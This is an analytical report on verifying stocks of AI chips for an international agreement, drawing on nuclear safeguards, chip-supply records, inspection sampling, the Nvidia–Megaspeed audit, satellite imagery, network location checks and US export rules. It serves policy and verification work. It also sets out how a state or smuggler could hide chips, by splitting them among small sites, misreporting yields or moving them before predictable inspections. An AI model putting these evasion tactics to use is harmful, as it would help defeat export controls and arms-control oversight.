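South Africa gave the IAEA thousands of pages of records after it gave up its nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Waste was again the weak point. According to the review of past stock checks, nobody knew exactly how much uranium-235 remained in the tails, which left an uncertainty of 526 kg in the HEU account. That was enough for 21 weapons by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kg each.

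The gap between the records and the stock was less than a fifth of that uncertainty. The IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declaration was consistent with the plants' history, although it couldn't rule out hidden HEU. Inspectors settled the matter only by remeasuring the waste, which took several years even though the program was small and the government cooperated.

North Korea's declaration failed a similar check. In 1992 the country said it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, and it gave inspectors the product, which contained 2.4% plutonium-240. The plutonium left in the waste should have had the same composition, but samples of it contained about 2.25%. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of undeclared plutonium. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) reports that the samples indicated three rounds of separation.

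The samples showed that the declaration was false but not how much plutonium North Korea had made, and the IAEA never fully reconstructed the country's production. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) points out that inspectors can take some of the necessary measurements only at certain times, long after a reactor has made the plutonium. If a country ends its cooperation before then, inspectors never get those measurements. Estimates of North Korea's uranium are even less certain. Friess and colleagues cite a range of 300 to 1,700 kg of highly enriched uranium, which is wide partly because the country may have enrichment plants that outsiders haven't identified.

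Shortfalls also occur at plants under regular inspection. In 2003, Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant, which separated plutonium from spent fuel, had recovered 206 kg less than expected since 1977, or about 3% of roughly 6.9 tons. The government later attributed all but 59 kg of the shortfall to waste and radioactive decay.

### How chips differ

Plutonium passes through a plant as liquid, powder and metal. Some of it sticks in the pipes, and every measurement adds some error. Inspectors who count chips one by one avoid both problems, although owners could still hide chips or falsify records.

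*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources and nuclear plants are relatively spread out.

Old errors also become less important faster in a chip account than in a plutonium account. The United States lost only half a ton of plutonium to radioactive decay in 65 years, so a mistake from 1955 still affects its balance. At the current growth rate, chips more than five years old make up less than 1% of the world's computing capacity, so errors in counting them have little effect on the total. A production freeze would end this advantage.

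Other differences make chips harder to account for. A teardown can't show how many chips a factory made, and the factory has no known equivalent of irradiated graphite. Graphite records a reactor's output because it stays in place and neutrons change it predictably. A chip factory replaces worn parts, flushes out its chemicals and uses the same machines for different products. Baker adds that enrichment plants scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Researchers could still find a useful trace in chip factories, as they may have done with PTFE in enrichment plants.

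Another difference is that companies sell AI chips by the million to customers around the world, while governments own most weapons material and guard it closely. A chip count therefore depends more on private buyers and resellers than a count of weapons material does.

Baker is still cautiously optimistic, and argues that with enough preparation, the main obstacles to verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame. This preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets and starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen later. Baker's rough calculations also suggest that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less, but they date from early 2023, before companies had sold the vast majority of today's computing capacity.

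The nuclear record supports part of this argument. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection system for each of three types of treaty. That record wouldn't include undetected failures, however, and weaker systems repeatedly missed secret plants. Inspectors investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. In three, they acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in the fourth, Iraq, they had special powers after the Gulf War.

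The precedents are weakest for large stocks that existed before inspections began. South Africa's program was small, and inspectors have never verified all the weapons material in the United States or Russia. An agreement on AI chips would probably begin with millions of chips already in use.

### What a fab could offer inspectors

Chipmaking has no equivalent of graphite, so inspectors would have to compare many records of the same production. Baker suggests installing instruments on chipmaking machines or their power supplies, monitoring purchases of materials and watching what leaves the site. A fab could also provide machine logs, wafer histories and records of its masks, the plates that hold the circuit patterns. Each mask belongs to one design, so these records could show which wafers carried AI chips rather than phone chips.

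Fetter's warning about falsified records applies to fabs too, because they keep their logs on computers. But a false history has to be consistent with other records. Suppose a fab processed 50,000 wafers and declared 45,000. If each wafer needed 35 exposures, the machines would have made 175,000 more exposures than the declared output required. The fab would also have bought about 11% more chemicals, and its suppliers would have their own records of those sales.

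Chemical purchases are only a rough guide to a fab's output, because fabs also use chemicals on test wafers and repeated steps. Under the test used for the chip balance, inspectors who could predict the use of one material with a standard error of 5% could reliably detect hidden production only above about 16% of output. Using nine materials with independent errors would lower this threshold to 5.5%. If the materials shared errors, the threshold would be higher, as with the Russian reactors.

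Even perfect wafer records wouldn't expose a false yield. If a fab processed 100,000 wafers with 137 Ascend 950 dies on each, and reported that 30% of the dies worked when 35% did, it could hide 685,000 working dies. After packaging losses, that would be enough for about 270,000 chips. The machine logs and chemical purchases would still match the declaration exactly, because the fab would have misstated only its waste. The American and South African accounts of nuclear material were also weakest on waste.

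Inspectors could require the fab to keep its rejected dies. In this example, the fab would have 8.9 million rejects but would need 9.6 million to support its declaration. Storage would be easy, since bare dies are less than a millimeter thick and all of them would fill about 3 cubic meters. Inspectors could count them and retest a sample to check that they didn't work and came from the right design.

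This would help only with future production. Fabs have probably discarded most of their old rejects, and they control their own logs. For chips they have already made, their suppliers' records may be the most useful evidence.

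## Inspecting sites and matching chips to records

Suppliers' records show how many chips a country should have, but inspectors have to visit sites to confirm that the chips exist and are where their owners say. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the entries on a list are false, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Chips that aren't on any list are much harder to find.

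### An on-site check

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an inspection of a data center could work under US export controls:

1. Before the visit, the company submits its export license, a list of chips with serial numbers, a rack map showing where the machines are, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors.
2. The inspectors choose a random sample of chips from the list.
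3. At the site, they find those chips, compare the serial numbers with the list and check that the machines work.
4. They photograph the equipment, and the camera records the time and location.
5. They write a report listing every discrepancy, the company's explanation and any follow-up needed.

Inspectors need to check that the machines work, because in the Supermicro case replica servers allegedly stood in for real ones. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check their guides' credentials and look for tampered labels. For stronger confirmation, they suggest sending a cryptographic challenge to the chip itself.

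Inspectors also need a reliable list of the chips a company has now. US export filings show only how many chips it has received over the years, and the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Foreign data centers in one pre-approval program do have to keep such logs and report twice a year.

### How many chips to check

An entry is false if the chip is missing, fake or somewhere else. If a share *f* of the entries is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random:

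Chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing chip. That chance is nearly the same whether the list has 50,000 chips or 2 million.

| False share | False entries on a list of 2 million | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 59 |
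| 1% | 20,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2,995 |

If a government moved 100,000 chips to a secret site but left them on its list, 59 checks would probably expose the move. A balance built from today's public estimates would detect a gap of 100,000 H100e only 8% of the time.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently from the whole list. But chips tend to disappear a whole server or site at a time. Checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers would cover 304 chips. If whole servers were missing, though, this would amount to only 38 independent checks, and the chance of catching a 1% shortfall would fall to 32%. Visiting only a few sites is worse. If a country declared 100 sites of equal size and one was empty, a team that visited five at random would have a 5% chance of finding out, however many chips it checked at each.

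Entries can be false without anyone cheating. If 0.5% of entries were out of date because technicians had moved chips, 300 checks would find at least one false entry 78% of the time. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of how many chips are missing. If three of 300 sampled chips were missing, the best estimate would be 1%, but the 95% range would run from 0.2% to 2.9%, or from 4,000 to 58,000 chips on a list of 2 million.

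Sampling a list can't reveal chips that aren't on it. Suppose a country has 2 million chips, lists 1.8 million of them truthfully and keeps the rest at a secret site. Inspectors could check all 1.8 million entries without finding a mistake. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early reliance on facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program.

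Inspectors could find some unlisted chips in two ways. They could pick chips from the racks and look for them on the list, which would expose undeclared chips at declared sites. They could also draw serial numbers from a supplier's shipping records and ask the buyers to produce those chips. If 5% of the chips were at a secret site, 59 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For chips made in the country, inspectors would need the factory's records.

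### Video checks and return requests

A random sample of 300 chips could be spread over dozens of sites, so inspectors need cheaper options than visiting them all. One is a video check, in which staff walk through the data center with a camera while an auditor tells them where to go and which racks to open. The auditor can ask them to hold up a code to show that the video is live, but convincing real-time fakes are a growing risk.

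Inspectors could also ask an owner to send in particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest allowing 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate, a deadline that makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country first. Sending in 300 chips from a stock of 2 million would involve 0.015% of them, far less than the 0.4–0.8% that operators replaced each year on the Delta computer.

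They rate return requests as highly effective and video as moderately effective, but these ratings are based on judgment rather than tests. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown's CSET, describes both methods as less robust than checking chip locations over a network.

### Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed

In 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed's chip inventory at the US government's request. According to Grunewald, Nvidia found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 imported chips and at first couldn't find the other 50,000, or 37%. With a shortfall that large, ten random checks would find at least one missing chip 99% of the time.

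Nvidia's public statements were more reassuring. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December, Nvidia said it had visited more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but Jensen Huang, its former chief executive, said the company had counted every one.

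Stanciuc also describes the 50,000 differently, as chips missing from the count Nvidia gave US officials of sales to Megaspeed through hardware partners. If that is right, Nvidia may have been checking a list of only 86,000 chips. That would explain the statement in mid-November, because every chip on the list could have been in place while the other 50,000 went unchecked. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that month, although Nvidia says it had banned sales to the company in June. If Nvidia left these chips out of its count, they would account for about a third of the gap.

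There are other reasons for doubt. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-center operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that Nvidia staff had found some equipment still in boxes at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers. He said Nvidia's lawyer stopped shipments after Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the staff inspect some of the boxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in Shanghai. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

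To settle the matter, investigators would first need a complete list of serial numbers from Nvidia and its server makers, matched with customs records. They would also need a dated record of where Nvidia's staff saw each of the 50,000 chips, confirmed by the site operators. If they drew 300 of the 50,000 serial numbers at random and found every chip, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 500 were missing.

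Electricity bills would also help check how many chips a site is running. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per chip, 136,000 chips would use about 200 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* mentions gaps between Megaspeed's declared data-center capacity and its imports, which could mean that chips were diverted or that many have not been installed.

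CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, which is now under way. But a count in late 2026 can't fully establish where the chips were a year earlier, and it may not be independent because Megaspeed chose the firm. The US government, which has more power to obtain records than a law firm does, confirmed a criminal investigation in November, according to Haslam's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* (2026).

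Suppliers aren't neutral inspectors either. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a report that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. Prosecutors later charged a co-founder of Supermicro with smuggling.

### Finding data centers from above

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites because the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and much of the cooling equipment is outdoors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on November 6, 2026, follows the growth of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia:

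| Date | What the satellite images showed | Power for computing | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, cooling fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1, but none above Building 4 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4's fans turning, cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5's fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |

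The fans are visible because a satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so anything moving leaves a colored trace. Epoch AI expects Building 2 to bring the total to 104,000 H100e in late December. A local government announced a completion filing for the building in September, and Epoch AI allows three months to install the servers.

The images are good evidence that a building is running, but not of how many chips it contains. Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment, then uses company statements and the chips available to Huawei to estimate computing capacity. It also assumes that about 76% of the rack space is in use, the reported rate for the area. The estimate of 81,000 H100e would rise to 107,000 if the racks were full and fall to 53,000 if they were half full. If the same 170 megawatts powered Nvidia's GB200s, the campus would have about 240,000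 H100e.

A single campus also holds only a small share of the country's AI chips. At the end of 2025, Horinger's one running building had about 1% of China's estimated stock. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several independent checks. Its author contributed to Epoch AI's data-center project, so the paper and the project do not confirm the method independently.

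### How much power a hidden stock needs

Horinger uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e, or about 210 megawatts per 100,000. Newer chips need much less power per H100e. The estimates below cover the servers but not their cooling. They assume 6.5 kilowatts for a server with eight A100s and 125 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GB200s, and they use CoreWeave's average for the H100.

| Chip | Chips for 100,000 H100e | Power |
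|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 320,000 | 260 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 125,000–250,000 | 210 MW |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 100,000 | 150 MW |
| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 40,000 | 70 MW |

Even 70 megawatts in one place needs large cooling equipment and a substantial grid connection. But the owner could divide the 40,000 GB200s among 35 sites, each with 16 racks and a load of 2 megawatts. Such a site could look like an ordinary factory or office building from above. The owner could also put the racks in data centers built for other purposes.

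Splitting the chips among sites would make it harder to train one very large model on all of them, but each site would still have about 1,100 GB200s, which is within Unemployment Labs' estimate for training DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Electricity companies' records might reveal unusual customers, but a government hiding chips could withhold those records.

Chips in storage are even harder to find, because they need no power or cooling. The 40,000 GB200s would fill about 560 racks, which would fit side by side on a basketball court. Satellites can therefore help find large working data centers, but finding small or idle stocks depends on purchase records and informants.

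### Checking locations over a network

The time a chip takes to answer a cryptographic challenge limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Forwarding the challenge to a chip in China would therefore take too long.

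A slow reply shows much less, because it could come from a distant chip or a poor connection. If the verifier accepted replies within 30 milliseconds to allow for ordinary internet delays, a smuggler with a fast private line could get a reply from Guangzhou in time. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an attacker who controlled one of the verifier's servers could falsify the timing. They recommend a dense network of servers near places with a high risk of smuggling.

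By one estimate, the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

Chips without power can't reply, so the method wouldn't have found anything in Megaspeed's boxes. If 2% of 2 million chips failed each year, about 110 a day would also stop replying, and inspectors would have to distinguish these from smuggled chips.

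CSET therefore recommends using network checks to generate leads and physical inspections to follow them up. It also recommends that a single body track where each chip should be, even after several resales, and that a certified third party run the servers. It concludes that the system would help enforcement at a feasible cost, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

### US reporting rules

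The US government already receives some of the records a count would need. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025) describes a rule that improved reporting on chip factories' newer customers. Such reports could help expose an intermediary like the one that bought Huawei's dies from TSMC. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires companies seeking licenses for chips such as the H200 to state how many they have shipped in the United States.

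A much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

The rule also covers rented computing. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the bureau had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing wasn't subject to export controls. Now an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an arms embargo.

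Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centers. A chip's total is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits. An H100 scores 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that already provide more than this have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The requirement exempts recommendation systems such as those of online stores.

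License applications could help the government better estimate how much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk could only narrow to between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100e. But an application describes what a company plans to do with its chips, so someone still has to check how the company uses them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

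### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to check whether smugglers have diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, but it isn't yet law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reported on November 18 that lawmakers were negotiating it as part of the annual defense bill, with a final text expected in December.

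The bill would allow inspections or company attestations instead of tracking over a network, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could implement them.

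Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. If owners can predict a visit, they can move chips in or out beforehand, and the sampling formula no longer applies. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, so it might not take effect until late 2027.

The requirement would apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it might not cover chips already installed abroad unless they are moved. It would not cover the chips China makes itself, which account for nearly half of the country's estimated stock at the end of 2025. Inspecting those would require China's consent.

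## Setting the starting count for chips made before an agreement

An agreement could require factories to register every new AI chip, but millions of unregistered chips would already exist. Inspectors would have to trace those from old records, and any they missed would stay uncounted until the chips wore out. If the starting count left out 500,000 H100e and 2% of them failed each year, half would still work after 34 years. At an annual failure rate of 5%, half would fail in 13 or 14 years, and at 9%, in about seven.

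Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth tracing even if new production soon dwarfs them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. Their draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about four years for a run that size, while a hidden stock of 100,000 would need less than six hours.

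### From declarations to a factory registry

The published proposals have much in common. Combined with the checks described in earlier sections, they suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. Each country declares its chips as of a fixed date, with the model, serial number, owner and location of each one.
2. Chip designers, factories and server makers hand over several years of delivery records, which give the verifier a separate list.
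3. The verifier matches the two lists and compares the totals with supplies of memory and packaging, customs records and electricity use.
4. Inspectors check a random sample of the declared chips and ask buyers to produce chips that appear only in the delivery records.
5. Owners move their chips to monitored sites, where inspectors record each chip's built-in identity.
6. From then on, factories register each new chip and ship only to licensed customers, with auditors from both sides watching.

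Matching serial numbers reveals discrepancies that comparing totals would miss. Suppose suppliers delivered 3 million chips to a country that declares 2.85 million. The totals differ by 150,000. But if only 2.7 million serial numbers appear on both lists, 300,000 delivered chips are undeclared and 150,000 declared chips have no delivery record. Owners may have scrapped, resold or hidden the undeclared chips. The chips without delivery records could have been smuggled in or made domestically, or the delivery records could be incomplete.

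Governments would probably negotiate for months, which would give owners time to hide chips before the declaration. The verifier could make this harder by also asking where each chip was on a date before the talks began. Owners would then have to explain any chips that had moved since.

Foreign delivery records don't cover the chips that China makes itself. The verifier would need records from Huawei, SMIC and the smaller makers to count those. The older Ascend chips contain TSMC dies and Samsung memory, so those two companies could provide a partial check on them.

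The factory registry would also need Taiwan's help because TSMC is based there. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

### What the proposals ask for and what they would miss

Scher and colleagues would require owners to keep any group of chips above 16 H100e in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. It would also cover any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Eleven of Huawei's 910Cs would exceed that memory limit, although their combined arithmetic speed is only 8.8 H100e.

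The starting count would therefore leave out small groups of chips by design. In principle, a government could split 100,000 H100e into 6,250 legal groups and bring them together later. The draft is meant to prevent this by counting chips as one group if they are in the same place, have fast connections between machines or work together on a task. Inspectors would still have to discover that separate groups met one of these conditions.

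To find larger groups, the draft relies on supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence agencies, informants, and challenge inspections of sites that a country has not declared or whose declarations are in doubt. It rejects voluntary submission because some owners would refuse and neither government would believe the other. Scher and colleagues concede that a secret state project could still defeat the agreement, and that it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work.

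In the draft, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus. Taken alone, the article on decision-making would let either country block an inspection of its own secret site.

The other detailed proposal is *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that allows AI development to continue under joint supervision, whereas the draft treaty tries to halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as necessary. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, the two governments would trace old chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would then move nearly all of these chips to licensed data centers that both sides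 could audit. The project estimates, according to the blog, that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, report that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that governments could declare. Inspectors could therefore start with relatively few sites, but a government could still remove chips before the inspectors arrived.

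A third approach to verification uses six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The first three check what known chips are doing, so they can't find undeclared chips. Only the last three, which rely on people, would help much with the starting count. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology for data centers will probably take one or two years to prepare.

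### How many chips China could hide

The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much AI computing capacity a government could keep back. A reader of its *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, quoted the estimate from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent diversion effort one year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

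The last condition is important because American officials might strongly suspect a diversion that still fell within this range. The estimate is for an effort that starts a year ahead, so a government that had been setting chips aside for three years might have more.

The scenario has a world stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, according to an author's reply in an AI Futures Project discussion. Growth at the current rate would bring the total to about 350 million by then, so the scenario assumes a slowdown. The table uses the 200 million total to convert the published figures.

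| Figure | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median quoted by the reader | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Top of the 80% interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Chips left over if governments trace 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% |

The 98.5% figure is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the estimate, not its middle.

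The meaning of the 1.5 million median is less clear. A scenario author replied that it was the figure "before accounting for detection". The reader disagreed, because the quoted interval already excludes diversions that would give the United States unambiguous evidence. The numbers don't settle the question. If the distribution is lopsided, as in the smuggling estimates, the median should be near the geometric midpoint of the interval, about 0.37%, or 750,000 H100e out of 200 million. That is half the reader's figure, but the midpoint would be 1.5 million if the world stock had reached 400 million by the time of the deal.

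The estimate also depends on judgment. The AI Futures Project says that many on its team had different intuitions about covert projects, that it remains substantially uncertain, and that more work could significantly improve the analysis.

The project argues that a hidden stock of this size is tolerable because a covert project using it could advance only slowly. It estimates that with a tenth of the computing capacity for research, an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In the scenario, AI research uses about half of the world's 200 million H100e, which is 200 times the covert project's 500,000. If each factor of ten had the same effect, the covert project would be about 60 times slower, with a range from 18 to 120. This result is only a rough guide, because it extends the estimate well beyond a single factor of ten.

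### Shares of the world's stock and of China's

The 1.4% error is a share of the world's chips, so it can't be compared directly with the error in today's estimates of China's chips, which is a share of China's stock. At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100e and China had about 2.1 million. Applied to that world stock, the AI Futures Project's interval would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100e, or 1% to 13% of China's stock. The current 90% interval for China's total is 1.4 million H100e wide, which is two-thirds of China's stock and 7% of the world's.

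Even on the same base, the project assumes a large improvement. With today's public estimates, inspectors could reliably detect a gap only if it reached about 1.5 million H100e, or 7.5% of the world stock. The top of the project's interval is less than a fifth of that, and less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, which is 660,000 H100e. However, many owners of smuggled chips might declare them under an agreement, and by 2029 those 660,000 H100e would be only 0.33% of the scenario's world stock.

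Such a diversion could take a small or large share of China's new chips, depending on its size. Suppose the world stock doubled in the year before the deal and China acquired a tenth of the new chips. Setting aside 0.1% of the world stock would take 2% of China's new chips for that year. Setting aside 1.4% would take 28%, which would leave its companies with a large shortage unless China also used older chips. Analysts might notice a shortage that large, although they couldn't be certain of the cause.

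### A growing stock compared with a freeze

Suppose a government hides 500,000 H100e while 200 million are under monitoring. If a share *d* of the hidden chips fails each year and the monitored stock grows by a factor *g*, then after *t* years:

Hidden chips as a share of monitored chips = 500,000 × (1 − d)ᵗ ÷ (200 million × gᵗ)

The table uses a 5% annual failure rate for the hidden chips, except where they are in storage. Growth is net of failures, and in a freeze the monitored chips also fail at 5% a year.

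| What happens to the monitored stock | At the start | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doubles every year | 0.25% | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| It grows by 30% a year | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Production stops | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Production stops and the hidden chips are in storage without failing | 0.25% | 0.29% | 0.32% |
| Production stops after owners destroy 90% of the monitored chips | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

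While production continues, even a large error in the starting count soon has little effect on the balance between countries. Under a production freeze, the error stays the same size relative to the total, and it can grow if the hidden chips wear out more slowly than the monitored ones. In the AI Futures Project discussion, a scenario author said that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little geopolitical advantage while the world's monitored capacity kept growing, but might gain an advantage if governments had dismantled the chip supply chain.

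A reader objected that GPUs mostly break after about five years, which would hurt a covert project that couldn't buy new ones. The available failure data suggest that many would last longer, especially in storage. The reader also thought espionage would have an over 70% chance of uncovering such a project, but gave no calculation, and expected both governments to be too afraid of AI to attempt one. Another participant answered that two frightened governments would agree on a stricter limit, but would still have an incentive to cheat because each would gain power over the other by secretly going slightly beyond it.

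Growth in the world's computing capacity shrinks the hidden chips' share of it but doesn't reduce what those chips can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. If a covert project could use every advance, its 387,000 surviving H100e after five years could do the work of 94 million at the start. That could be enough to cross a fixed threshold of danger.

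Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. The AI Futures Project would limit progress in algorithms but let monitored computing capacity grow, because knowledge of new methods can reach a covert project but new chips can't. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this growth would give more and more companies and countries enough chips for a very rapid jump in AI capabilities, which any one of them could carry out in secret. Governments would be adding monitored chips to make the hidden ones less important, but this would also increase the damage if the agreement collapsed.

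### Ways to improve the starting count

The most useful step is to start keeping records before there is an agreement. The stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, so most of the chips that will exist on any future starting date have yet to be made. The table shows a case where a registry covers every new chip without error, while the count of older chips stays uncertain by about 33% in either direction, close to today's error for China.

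| Registry begins | Share of the stock that is older than the registry | Error in the starting count |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the agreement | 100% | ±33% |
| 1 year before | 38% | ±13% |
| 2 years before | 15% | ±5% |
| 3 years before | 6% | ±2% |

A registry that began in early 2027 would have two years of records by the start of 2029, the year of the scenario's deal. China's stock is growing more slowly, by a factor of about 1.7 in 2026 according to the rough update given earlier. At that rate, reaching an error of 5% would take about three and a half years.

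The United States could start part of this registry alone, by requiring Nvidia and other American designers to record every chip and its successive owners. That would eventually help to identify smuggled chips, because the records would list each one under an owner who no longer had it. The American records wouldn't cover Huawei's chips, so China would have to keep its own. The United States would have reason to doubt China's records unless auditors could later examine the factories.

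Intelligence agencies could also start early. CNAS (2025) proposed that the US government make intelligence on export-control enforcement a top priority and set up a joint team to analyze the scale and locations of chip smuggling. It also suggested that Congress authorize a whistleblower measure.

Rewards for informants would work best against sites with many staff. Suppose 200 people know about a secret data center and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it within three years is 95% (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰). If only ten people know about a warehouse of unused chips, the chance is 14%. A government would choose those ten carefully, so the true chance could be much lower. A large reward could still be small compared with the value of the chips. At $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s are worth $2.5 billion, and 1% of that is $25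 million. Informants would also need protection, and probably a way to leave the country with their families.

An amnesty for late declarations would mainly help with private owners, many of whom may have bought smuggled chips that they would otherwise be afraid to declare. Reselling these chips is legal in China, so owners might care less about a promise not to prosecute than about a promise that they could keep using the chips at a monitored site. The amnesty should cover only chips that arrived before its announcement, or it would encourage people to smuggle in more before the deadline. It would not help with chips the government itself had decided to hide.

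Even if an amnesty succeeded and owners declared 600,000 smuggled H100e, the verifier would know that the low estimates of smuggling were wrong, but not how many chips were still undeclared. If we fit a lognormal distribution to Epoch AI's range and treat the declarations only as a minimum, the undeclared remainder has a median of about 280,000 H100e and a 5% chance of exceeding 1.2 million.

Governments could also wait for the old chips to become less important. This makes sense after an agreement has begun, if monitored production continues and progress in algorithms is slow. Delaying the agreement itself is riskier. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them as they come to see AI as strategically important. Without a registry, each year of delay would also add more unrecorded chips.
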